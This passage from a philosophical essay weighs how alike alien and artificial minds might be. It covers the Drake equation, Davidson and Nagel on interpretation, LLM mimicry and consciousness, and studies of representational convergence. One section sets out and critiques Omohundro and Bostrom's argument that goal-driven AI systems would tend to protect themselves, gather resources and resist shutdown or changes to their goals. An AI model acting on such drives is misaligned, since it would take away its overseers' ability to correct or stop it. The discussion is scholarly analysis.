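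Kukla thinks communication may not need shared science at all, since babies learn their parents' language without first having any topic in common with them. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* replies that babies and parents already share a biology and a home. An alien in the same room could at least point at things, which a radio signal can't do.

Whiteson and Warner bring these doubts together by adding four terms to the Drake equation: the fraction of civilisations that do science, that could communicate with us, that ask similar questions, and that arrive at similar answers. One civilisation in 16 would meet all four conditions if each fraction were a half, and one in 10,000 if each were a tenth. Nobody has data for any of these fractions. They probably aren't independent, since aliens who ask the same questions as us about the same universe would be more likely to reach similar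 answers.

### Different goals, similar means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a different argument for likeness in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). AI systems with almost any goal, he argued, would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and combined it with the claim that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. On his view, minds could differ widely in their final goals and still tend to pursue them by similar means.

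Suppose one machine exists to plant trees and another to calculate the digits of pi. Their goals are different, but both machines can do more with more energy, and both will achieve less if someone switches them off early. This is true even if neither machine fears death or enjoys power. Omohundro and Bostrom don't assume that machines have instincts, although people sometimes dismiss their argument as anthropomorphism on the grounds that only evolved animals have a survival instinct. Minsky had the beginnings of the idea in 1985, when he included allocating scarce resources and looking after one's own welfare among the things any good problem-solver would need to do.

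A choice between two doors illustrates the reasoning. The first door leads to a single outcome, and the second leads to a corridor where the agent can later choose among nine others. If an agent ranks the ten outcomes in a random order, its favourite is behind the second door nine times out of ten. Agents that want quite different things will therefore mostly choose the second door, because it keeps more options open.

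The figure of nine in ten depends on treating every ranking as equally likely, but evolution and engineers both produce some goals far more often than others. A machine whose only goal is to finish one small job and then stop gains little from extra resources or a longer life. Getting resources also takes time and effort, so an agent may do better with what it has, especially if others would resist. The argument applies best to agents that have ambitious, long-term goals and plan well ahead, and showing that a particular machine is such an agent requires separate evidence.

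The likeness is also very abstract. Bacteria swimming towards food and banks building up reserves are both gathering resources, but we couldn't learn much about banks by studying bacteria. If we learned that an alien wanted resources, we still wouldn't know which ones, or whether it would take them, trade for them or make do with fewer, and those details matter most to anyone who has to live near it.

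### Same results, different methods

A limit on computation usually restricts what a mind can achieve without determining which method it uses. Suppose someone has to put ten cards in order by comparing two at a time. The cards could start in any of 3,628,800 orders, and 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2,097,152 (2²¹) of them, so every such method will sometimes need at least 22 comparisons. This holds for people, machines and aliens. But many different methods come close to the limit, and someone who drops each card into a numbered slot avoids the limit by making no comparisons.

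Minsky's argument from economy gives us reason to expect that any capable mind can learn, plan and recognise things again, but we can't infer from it how the mind does so. Likewise, a working transmitter is evidence that its builders can predict what electric currents will do, but not of how they make those predictions. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about behaviour and intermediate goals, and would apply equally to a planner made of neurons or silicon.

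The sparseness principle and the economy thesis are more ambitious because they are meant to describe inner workings. They also need the premise that there is only one easy way to do the job. Watumull and Chomsky quote the cognitive scientist C. R. Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King, who argue that the logic of computation dictates some basic features of any powerful computing device, whatever it is made of. This must be right for some features. For example, a system that uses today's discoveries next week needs some kind of memory. But brains and computers seem to store information very differently, and the theory of computation also gives a reason to expect variety. Turing showed that one universal machine can carry out any computation that another machine can, so two devices with very different parts can give the same answers.

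## How could we tell that something very unlike us has a mind?

If devices with very different parts can give the same answers, we have to recognise a mind by what it does rather than by its parts. But suppose a probe finds something on another planet whose activity looks nothing like speech, planning or perception. If someone suggests that it thinks in a way wholly unlike ours, it is hard to see what evidence they could offer, because any sign of thought we could recognise would be a way in which it resembled us.

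In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson developed this objection for minds that use language. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience, and some writers hold that people with different schemes in effect live in different worlds. Davidson ties schemes to languages, so two speakers share a scheme if we can translate one's language into the other's. A completely alien scheme would then belong to speakers whose language we could never translate.

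A quick way to rule out a language we couldn't interpret is to say that anything showing we couldn't interpret some activity as language would also show that it wasn't language. Davidson thinks this is true but unsatisfactory as it stands, because it simply makes translatability part of the definition of a language. He tries to reach the same conclusion by argument instead.

1. If we can't translate something, we need another reason to call it a language. One suggestion is that its sentences fit the speakers' experience.
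2. Fitting all the evidence there could ever be is the same as being true. So an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
3. The logician Alfred Tarski held that a theory of truth for a language must tell us, for every sentence, when it is true. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the first.
4. Davidson concludes that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation, and so no clear idea of a true but untranslatable one.

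A language that we could translate only in part raises a different problem, which Davidson illustrates with boats. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You work out what the word means by assuming that your friend sees what you see.

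With a complete stranger, we would know neither the beliefs nor the meanings, and we need each to work out the other. All we could observe is which sentences the stranger accepts as true, and when. Davidson argues that we can start only by assuming that the stranger is mostly right, by our own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson says it "is not an option", since without it there is no interpretation at all. It follows that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. (Davidson doesn't conclude that all speakers share one scheme. If it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.)

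### Impossible, or only impossible to identify?

The argument from charity is about what we could find out. If every attempt at translation failed, there might be no language, or there might be one we couldn't translate. Only the argument about truth would rule out the second possibility, and it seems too weak to do so. Tarski's test implies that we can't state, in our language, when the sentences of an untranslatable language are true, but those sentences might still be true.

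Thomas Nagel (1974) argues in *What is it like to be a bat?* that there are facts about a bat's experience that we may never have the concepts to describe. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes, and no human sense works like this. You can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in your mouth, but that tells you only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does. Nagel adds that Martians trying to understand human experience might fail in the same way, and might decide that there was nothing definite it was like to be human, which we know is false.

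Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which Edward (2009) examines in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel compares us with people who have the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old. We can conceive of things that they can't, and far cleverer beings might conceive of things that we can't. He accuses Davidson of idealism, meaning the view that nothing can exist unless we could conceive of it.

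Edward defends Davidson with the example of a child who knows the rules of chess. An expert explains how one player could force checkmate in four moves, and the child knows every word but can't follow the explanation. In the same way, there might be an English translation of an alien's remarks that no human could ever understand. Davidson can therefore accept that some things are beyond our understanding while denying that any truth is impossible to state in our language. This seems a fair answer to the charge of idealism, but it doesn't help us identify an alien mind, because we couldn't use a translation we can't understand to check whether the alien had said anything.

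Nagel doesn't tell us how to identify such a mind either. He is confident that bats have experiences because they are mammals, as we are, and aliens presumably wouldn't be. Nagel and Davidson are therefore less opposed than they seem. There may be minds we can't interpret, as Nagel's argument suggests, and Davidson gives a good reason to think that interpreting their speech could never show us that we had found one.

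### How much likeness does interpretation need?

Charity requires a stranger to be right about most of the things we can check, and to have beliefs consistent and connected enough for us to infer some from others. It doesn't require the stranger to have our senses, body or feelings, or to want what we want; we can interpret an enemy. Some of the agreement may come later, as we learn more. If Whiteson's plasma aliens talked mostly about currents that no human had studied, interpreters would first have to study the currents, and could then compare what the aliens said with what the currents did.

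Charity is closer to the geologist's working assumption of constant laws than to a uniformity assumption. It takes likeness for granted before there is any evidence of it, but no inquiry could begin without it. If no set of meanings both makes the stranger mostly right and helps us predict what the stranger will say next, we learn that the method doesn't work in this case.

The method is more dangerous when it succeeds. Suppose we had translated the languages of ten alien species and found that all ten agreed with us about most things. We couldn't conclude that minds are usually like ours, because our method of finding minds creates a selection effect. We can translate only speakers who mostly agree with us, so we would have found the same agreement even if only one in a million species with minds agreed with us that much.

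### Contact that fails

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote several books about failed contact, which Simons (2021) discusses in *A Philosophy of First Contact*. In *Solaris* (1961), scientists study a planet-wide ocean that seems to be alive. It alters the instruments they lower into it but never reacts the same way twice, and years of research produce no indisputable conclusion. In *His Master's Voice*, people receive what may be a message from the stars and can't settle whether it is one. In *Fiasco* (1986), a human ambassador lands on an inhabited planet and sees only structures like termite mounds. By the time he realises that the mounds are the aliens, he has missed the deadline for reporting back, and his expedition destroys them.

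Lem thought it was a myth that the human mind is ready to understand anything it meets. His novels show that researchers could have plenty of data and still not know what to ask, though they aren't evidence of how often contact would fail, because Lem decided how they would end. Simons compares this with the early study of electromagnetism. When Hans Christian Ørsted found in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle, researchers lacked the concepts to state such results generally. André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday had to do many exploratory experiments first. Simons concludes that contact with aliens might also succeed through long practical work, but that nobody can know beforehand whether it will.

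Researchers might also find evidence of a mind before they could translate anything. Suppose two groups of aliens, out of sight of each other, repeatedly do different things at the right moments to trap an animal between them, and always exchange radio pulses first. An observer could conclude that the pulses carried information without knowing what any of them meant. This still requires the aliens to be somewhat like us, because the observer has to recognise that they are trying to catch the animal. If their goals were as obscure as the behaviour of Lem's ocean, their cooperation might look like random activity.

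### The Copernican argument for alien consciousness

Even if we were sure that aliens communicated and cooperated, we wouldn't know whether they experienced anything. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2026) argue that we should presume they did. They call a being "behaviourally sophisticated" if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. These words describe only behaviour, and biologists use similar words for bacteria without implying that bacteria feel anything.

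Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that behaviourally sophisticated life arises independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If we were the only conscious species among all these forms of life, or one of very few, we would be extraordinarily lucky. They think we shouldn't believe we are that lucky without evidence, just as we shouldn't assume that we live at the centre of the universe. They call this the Copernican Principle of Consciousness.

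One objection is that everything is special in some way. Any particular sequence of five playing cards is as improbable as a royal flush dealt in order. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a royal flush is special because it wins at poker, is striking, or can be described very briefly, and that consciousness is special in similar ways. Another objection is that we plainly are special among things that contain carbon, most of which, like coal, aren't conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the principle applies only where we have no independent evidence of a difference. We have such evidence for coal but not for aliens who build spacecraft.

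The selection effect is a more serious problem. If only a conscious species can check from its own experience whether it is conscious, every species that checks will find that it is. As with curiosity, we could then infer nothing from our own case about how common consciousness is.

Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we can define an observer by its behaviour. A species that wrote essays about consciousness would then count as an observer even if it felt nothing. But our evidence that humans are conscious comes from our own experience, and a species without experience would have no such evidence. It is hard to think of a trait for which the selection effect is more plausible than consciousness.

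They also argue from symmetry, which doesn't require treating us as a random pick. If some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, the split is unlikely to be arbitrary, so we should expect an important difference between the two groups. The aliens might be unable to learn flexibly, for example, or be solid wood inside. Without such a difference, we should presume that they are conscious. This seems the better argument, but it supports only a weak presumption, because real aliens would differ from us in many ways and nobody knows which differences matter.

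### Why mimics are different

The presumption doesn't cover everything that behaves as if it were conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober define mimicry as a relation between a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has an outward sign that normally goes with some further feature, and the receiver takes it as a sign of that feature. The mimic has a similar sign because of how the receiver reacts to the resemblance. For example, a gopher snake (the mimic) shakes its tail in dry brush and sounds like a rattlesnake (the model). Predators (the receivers) avoid the sound because rattlesnakes are venomous, which explains why gopher snakes make it, although they have no venom.

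A toy that says "hello" is also a mimic. When people say "hello", they normally intend to greet someone. The toy makes the same sound because its designers expected children to hear it as a greeting, so the sound is not evidence that the toy intends anything. A mimic may still have the feature it appears to have. Viceroy butterflies resemble toxic monarchs and might be toxic to some predator too, but we would need evidence other than their wings to show this.

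Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that large language models are mimics in this sense. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model solely to match text that people wrote. If people had written different text, the model would produce different text, even if the rest of the world were the same. So when it describes being happy or afraid, it does so because people write this way and human readers will understand it. We therefore can't infer feelings from its words, as we normally can with people, but this doesn't show that it has none.

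They contrast this with a child learning to talk. The child copies the word "ball" while looking at a ball and understanding what the word refers to, and the child's crying is a direct result of being unhappy.

Later stages of training complicate the argument, because they can reward models for giving correct answers or achieving goals. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such models are no longer pure mimics, and that the argument wouldn't apply to a system trained mainly by acting in the world. It may therefore be best to apply the argument to each kind of behaviour separately. If developers reward a model for writing programs that work, its working programs are good evidence that it can program, but its statements about its feelings might still come mostly from imitating people.

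### Should aliens and robots take the same tests?

Schwitzgebel and Pober reject what they call the Parity Principle, the seemingly fair rule that if aliens and robots do equally well on the same tests, we should call both conscious or neither. They accept that if an alien and a robot were identical in every respect that matters for consciousness, both would be conscious or neither would. But we don't know which respects matter, so we have to rely on outward signs, and how strongly they count as evidence depends on how they came about.

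Two students give the same perfect answers in an exam, but one of them saw the answers the night before. The exam is good evidence that the other student knows the subject. The one who saw the answers may know it just as well, but we can't tell from the exam, so it is fair to ask that student for further evidence.

Schwitzgebel and Pober would not treat robots differently just because they are artificial. If aliens sent out self-repairing robotic probes to explore, they would presume that the probes were conscious, since nobody would have designed them to look conscious to us. They would not presume this of an alien animal that had evolved to imitate conscious beings. They expect mimics to be fairly rare, because mimicry needs special conditions. If viceroy butterflies outnumbered the monarchs they mimic, for example, predators would have less reason to avoid the pattern.

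This expectation is less secure for technology. If many species build machines that imitate them, as we have, and if machines outlast their makers, as Martin Rees expects, mimics could outnumber everything else. One option Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest is to apply the Copernican principle only to beings that aren't mimics. Astronomers who detected a signal from a machine would then need to know something about the machine's history before they could use the principle.

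### Does consciousness need our chemistry?

In a second paper, a draft from May 2026, Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, ask what conscious beings can be made of. A cup can be glass or ceramic but can't be air, so being a cup is flexible about its substrate, within limits. They argue that consciousness is flexible too:

1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
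2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

It would follow that consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates. "Substantially different" here means made of different basic chemical units, so a species with proteins built from other amino acids would qualify. That difference is much smaller than the one between a brain and a computer.

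The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, and Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey whose median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. A thousand species in the whole universe is a tiny fraction of that. But the paper they cite for the survey, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), found that the steps leading to intelligence probably take longer on average than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

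*A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species in the Universe* (Frank and Sullivan, 2015) calculated that for us to be the only technological species ever, the chance of one arising on a habitable planet would have to be about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴. At that chance, according to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), we could rerun the history of the universe 100 times and expect a technological species in only one of the runs. To expect a thousand species in a single run, we would need a chance 100,000 times higher, or about one in four billion billion. Nobody has evidence that the true chance is higher than that, even though it sounds very low.

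Pober and Schwitzgebel note that the first premise is easier to accept if we lower the standard from human-level behaviour to that of, say, a fish or an insect. If each galaxy had a million planets with animals like these, there would be a quintillion (10¹⁸) such planets.

**Different substrates.** Life on Earth builds its proteins from 20 amino acids, but chemists could choose about 10⁵⁴ sets using the same few elements. Ours is close to the best in some respects, though one search found thousands of others that also do well. Conditions elsewhere could favour other chemistries. In sulphuric acid, which is found in the clouds of Venus, silicon forms a wider range of stable compounds than in water, while most other elements form fewer. Life there might still use chains of carbon but attach silicon to them. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why such life couldn't become intelligent, though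 they quote chemists who say that life based on chains of silicon, as in much science fiction, is "almost certainly impossible". Intelligent life would need large bodies and cells that send fast signals, but bacteria and plants send signals without neurons.

Nobody has found life with a chemistry different from ours, or any life beyond the Earth. A large number of species also doesn't by itself make another chemistry likely. If each of a thousand species had an independent 1% chance of a different chemistry, the chance that all of them shared ours would be about 1 in 23,000. But if only one chemistry can support complex life, all of them will share it, however many there are.

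The third premise relies on the Copernican principle. Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of sophisticated species were, but less so if 20% were. They therefore suppose that at least 200 of the thousand are conscious. But those 200 might be exactly the species that share our chemistry, in which case we wouldn't be especially lucky and consciousness would still require that chemistry. To rule this out, they use the symmetry argument again, along with a second presumption, that our chemistry isn't special among those that can support sophisticated life. The argument is least persuasive to the people it is meant to convince, because someone who thinks consciousness depends on chemistry would reject that presumption.

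### What about computer chips?

Philosophers have usually approached this question by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave the same and report no change, which suggests that chips can support consciousness. Critics such as Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block reply that no chip could do exactly the same job, because a neuron's behaviour depends on tens of thousands of ion channels, gases that pass through cell membranes, and blood flow, among other things.

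Pober and Schwitzgebel think the critics are right. Humanlike consciousness may need something very like a human brain, but other kinds may not. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, explains this by analogy with flight. Perhaps only an eagle can fly exactly as an eagle does, but bats and insects fly too.

Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that their joint argument gives no such reason for today's chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we allow some other substrates, we need a reason to exclude any particular one that can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he distinguishes two possible reasons to exclude computers. Computers might be unable to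 do something that consciousness requires, although most leading theories require things that computers could in principle do, such as monitoring their own states. Or computers might do everything a conscious animal does and still lack experience because of what they are made of. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but thinks anyone who believes it needs an argument.

Their paper better supports Pober's position, since we can infer little about transistors from a different set of amino acids. But that doesn't make it likely that chips can't support consciousness. Even if Schwitzgebel is right that they might, the mimicry argument still applies, so we couldn't conclude that a chatbot is conscious just because it says it is.

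### Does the uncertainty multiply?

When Schwitzgebel announced the draft in a blog post, *New Paper in Draft* (2026), a reader objected that each premise is uncertain and that the uncertainties multiply. The reader suggested a probability of 30% for the first premise and 20% for the second given the first, which makes 6% for both, before considering the third. Schwitzgebel replied that he would put the probabilities much higher, and that nearly all reasoning depends on several uncertain premises. For example, you can reasonably plan to buy bagels at 8:30 if you think the shop closes at nine and stocks bagels, and that your car works. The reader answered that we have direct evidence about shops and cars, but none about alien civilisations.

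The reader is right about the evidence, but 6% would be the probability that the first two premises are both true, and the conclusion could be true even if they are false. Consciousness might be possible in other substrates even if the universe contained no aliens. A low probability for the premises therefore means that this argument gives its conclusion little support, but it doesn't make the conclusion unlikely.

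The reader also pointed out that the first two premises are in tension. If there are only a thousand sophisticated species in a trillion galaxies, complex life may need very particular conditions, including our chemistry. Supposing that there are far more species makes a variety of chemistries easier to believe, but makes the first premise harder to accept.

### Alike in consciousness, different in chemistry

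Pober and Schwitzgebel assume that aliens resemble us in being conscious, and use this to argue that they needn't resemble us in substrate. These claims are consistent, since minds can be alike in some respects and not in others. But a contra-uniformitarian will ask why we should presume that aliens share our consciousness but not our chemistry. Von Hegner used the Copernican principle to argue that alien life probably shares our basic biochemistry. If that were right, their second premise would probably be false.

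Schwitzgebel and Pober would answer that the principle covers only special properties, such as being conscious, and not properties like having a particular set of amino acids. But consciousness seems special partly because it matters so much to us, and we can't infer how common a trait is from how much we value it.

There may be a better reason to treat the two differently. Natural selection favours parts that work well, whatever they are made of, and it has produced wings of both skin and feathers. If consciousness helps animals do something useful, it could also evolve in more than one chemistry. But biologists would first have to find out what it does for animals on Earth, and whether an animal could do the same thing without it.

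## Do AI systems trained on human data turn out human-like?

Nobody can yet examine an alien mind, but researchers can look inside many of the AI systems that write essays and computer programs. If these systems resemble us, it may be because minds tend towards common forms, or because the systems learned the resemblance from human data. The resemblance would tell us something about aliens only if the first explanation is right.

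### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the space of possible minds. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that this space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and every kind of AI anyone might build.

Yudkowsky argued against generalising about AI in 2008. Humans all share one brain design, so human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, while the term "artificial intelligence" covers a vast range of the others. Even counting only designs that fit into a trillion bits, there could be as many as two to the power of a trillion possible minds, so a claim about all minds has an enormous number of chances to be false.

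This is a good reason to distrust claims about all minds, but it doesn't show that a machine mind will probably be unlike ours. Human-like designs take up very little of the space of possible minds, but the chance of getting one also depends on how the machine is made. Hardly any of the possible strings of 1,000 letters are readable English, yet a book in an English library is almost certainly in English, because writers don't choose letters at random.

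How likely a machine is to be human-like depends on how it is trained, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Even if only one possible design in a trillion is human-like, a particular training method could produce such a design half the time.

### Why a language model is not a second example

The first source of a language model's likeness to humans is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of text written mostly by people. Developers then usually train the model on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the program rates highly. Human preferences also affect which systems get built. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, accept that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning,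 and that this could lead to human-like systems even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

A language model therefore can't stand in for a second, independently evolved species when we estimate how much minds vary. Suppose humans score 100 on some trait, and training pulls the model to within 5 points of the human score, whatever that is. The model will score between 95 and 105 whether intelligent species typically differ by 2 points or by 200.

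Differences between AI systems and people can be more informative than similarities. If a system trained to behave like people produces that behaviour in a different way, we learn that the behaviour doesn't require human mechanisms. Training on text puts little direct pressure on a model to use those mechanisms, because it rewards the right next word however the model arrives at it. So we should expect a language model to resemble people more in what it writes than in how it produces the writing.

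### Do machines divide up the world in the same way?

Huh and colleagues proposed that AI systems represent the world internally in more similar ways as they become more capable, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Under this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a capable enough system trained on either should form much the same model of that world.

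A model's representation of a photograph or sentence is the list of numbers it produces inside itself in response. The lists in two models don't correspond number for number, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model treats as similar:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures whose lists of numbers are closest to its own. Do the same for its caption among the captions.
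3. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same in both models, divide by ten, and average over all the pictures.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, as measured by the fraction of neighbours the models shared. The highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, while two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. The researchers left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

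Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons for models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that certain learners would converge in an idealised world. If forks appear with knives 50 times as often as chance would predict, in both photographs and sentences, a learner trained on the photographs and one trained on the sentences will give the pair the same similarity, the logarithm of 50 (about 3.9), apart from a constant. The proof requires pictures and words to carry exactly the same information, which they don't. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

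A later theorem, from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), has a similar condition. It holds that models trained separately on pictures and text will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data depict the same world and the training examples pair up the same states of it. The paper also found that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn this shared representation. Its text model, with 109 million parameters, had representations that matched those of vision models better than the representations of language models 660 times larger did.

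Huh and colleagues also compared models with people and found that the similarities between colour words in language models closely match the similarities people see between colours. A program that learned only which colours occur together in photographs produced roughly the same arrangement. This is good evidence that these systems have picked up a human concept, but weaker evidence that any mind would have it, because the people who wrote the text had human eyes, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit those eyes. The ultraviolet colours that bees see, for example, would be missing from both sets of data.

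### Are the similarity scores too generous?

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have other cars as its neighbours only because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures and captions. The vision model could now match a car to others in the same pose, while the language model could match its caption to others about the same make. The score for one vision model paired with one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of that size.

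When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the whole collection as neighbours, the score hardly changed as the collection grew. So both kinds of model group cars together, but they arrange the cars within that group differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals that live in the same place but perceive different parts of it, such as a tick that senses warmth and a bat that hears echoes.

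Larger models can also get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score. Models with 32 and 24 layers give 768 comparisons, and the best of 768 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 100. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the captions among the pictures and measuring how high the best match got by chance. After the correction, models still placed the same items near each other, but most of the growth in similarity between their overall arrangements disappeared. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

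Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think these studies seem to conflict because their tests differ in strength. Two people who list the same towns as near London but give different distances to them would pass one test and fail a stricter one. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still tended to rise with the size of the language model. They leave open whether the overall arrangements are converging.

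Researchers also disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia pictures and found that the more recent ones no longer followed the upward trend. Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, blame the captions, which are short and often uninformative. They tested 21 language models on pictures that people had described carefully, and found that models with better general knowledge agreed more with a vision model (a correlation of 0.66). This held even when they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The agreement scores passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But skill at mathematical problems had no significant correlation with agreement, which suggests that the likeness is more in what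 the models know about things than in how they reason about them.

### Carrying a concept from one model to another

If two models share a concept, it should be possible to take it from one and use it in the other. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tried this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they found the change to a model's internal numbers that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that would line up one model's changes with another's, as you might turn one map to match a second. A rotation preserves the distances between the changes.

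In one experiment, researchers used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from one model's internal numbers to another's. They took the numbers for "elephant" in a language model trained only on text, subtracted those for "dog", rotated the result, and added it to the internal numbers of a second model that was processing a photograph of a dog. The second model then identified the animal as an elephant. The rotation also worked for words that weren't used to fit it, and in both directions between language models and image classifiers trained without text.

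This is stronger evidence of shared concepts than a similarity score, because the transferred concept changed what the second model did. But the image classifiers weren't independent of human concepts either, since people had chosen the 1,000 categories they were trained to sort photographs into. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that sharing a statistical model of their observations would not establish that models have found a single reality behind them. People also chose most of these systems' observations.

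### Same input, different reasoning

Systems that group things in similar ways may still reason differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. They then compared the models' internal activations on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers, where a simple test could not yet predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers.

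Murphy and Brostow found the opposite trend across 23 language models, with similarity rising from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late ones. They measured how words relate to one another on average across many texts, while Usama and Chang measured responses to particular problems. Both findings could be right, because two people can use every word in the same way and still approach a puzzle differently.

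Usama and Chang interpret their result as agreement about the input but not about reasoning. I put more weight on the disagreement, because they also found that untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864 against each other, while trained networks scored 0.612. Much of the similarity may therefore come from building the networks in similar ways. Training also matters, since Usama and Chang cite research which found that shared data and shared tasks both make models more alike. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) tests whether shared tasks have this effect by changing which tasks models learn from the same data.

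### Comparing models with brains

Most of these studies compare machines with other machines, which could resemble each other without resembling us. Other researchers record the brain activity of people listening to a story and look for a formula that links the recordings to the numbers a language model computes from the same text. They then test the formula on a part of the story they didn't use to find it.

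Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared language models with the brains of three people, who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks while a scanner measured the magnetic fields of their brains. The models' early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers matched later responses. In the nine main models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match averaged 0.99. Untrained models showed no such pattern. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest, which could have been chance, to 0.96 in the largest. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models follow a similar computational path.

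This is evidence that the inner workings are alike, but only in the order of the stages. Two systems may go through the same kinds of stages in the same order and still produce different results.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, are more doubtful. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages. But the choice of model layer made little difference, and a list that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence often predicted the activity about as well. The match may therefore come mostly from the meanings of individual words.

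The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Yang and colleagues' scanner took one image every two seconds, too slow to follow the stages Raugel and colleagues were timing. Yang and colleagues also relied mainly on BERT, an older type of model that reads the words on both sides of a gap. Raugel and colleagues found a much weaker match in timing for models of that type.

A model can also predict brain activity well without working the way a brain does. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) discusses a signal that ramps up over time, which a model could predict just by tracking each word's position.

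More recent studies compare models with specific brain systems. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) found that a model specialised in one area of thought matched the brain system for that area better than models specialised in other areas did. This held for three models and three sets of brain scans. Ismayilzada and Beaty (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used scans of 170 people thinking of unusual uses for objects. Larger models matched one of the two brain networks they examined better than smaller models did, but size made no clear difference for the other.

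A match specific to one area of thought is harder to explain as an accident of word order. It still doesn't show that the model and the brain carry out the same steps, which researchers can learn only by tracing them.

### How one model added 36 and 59

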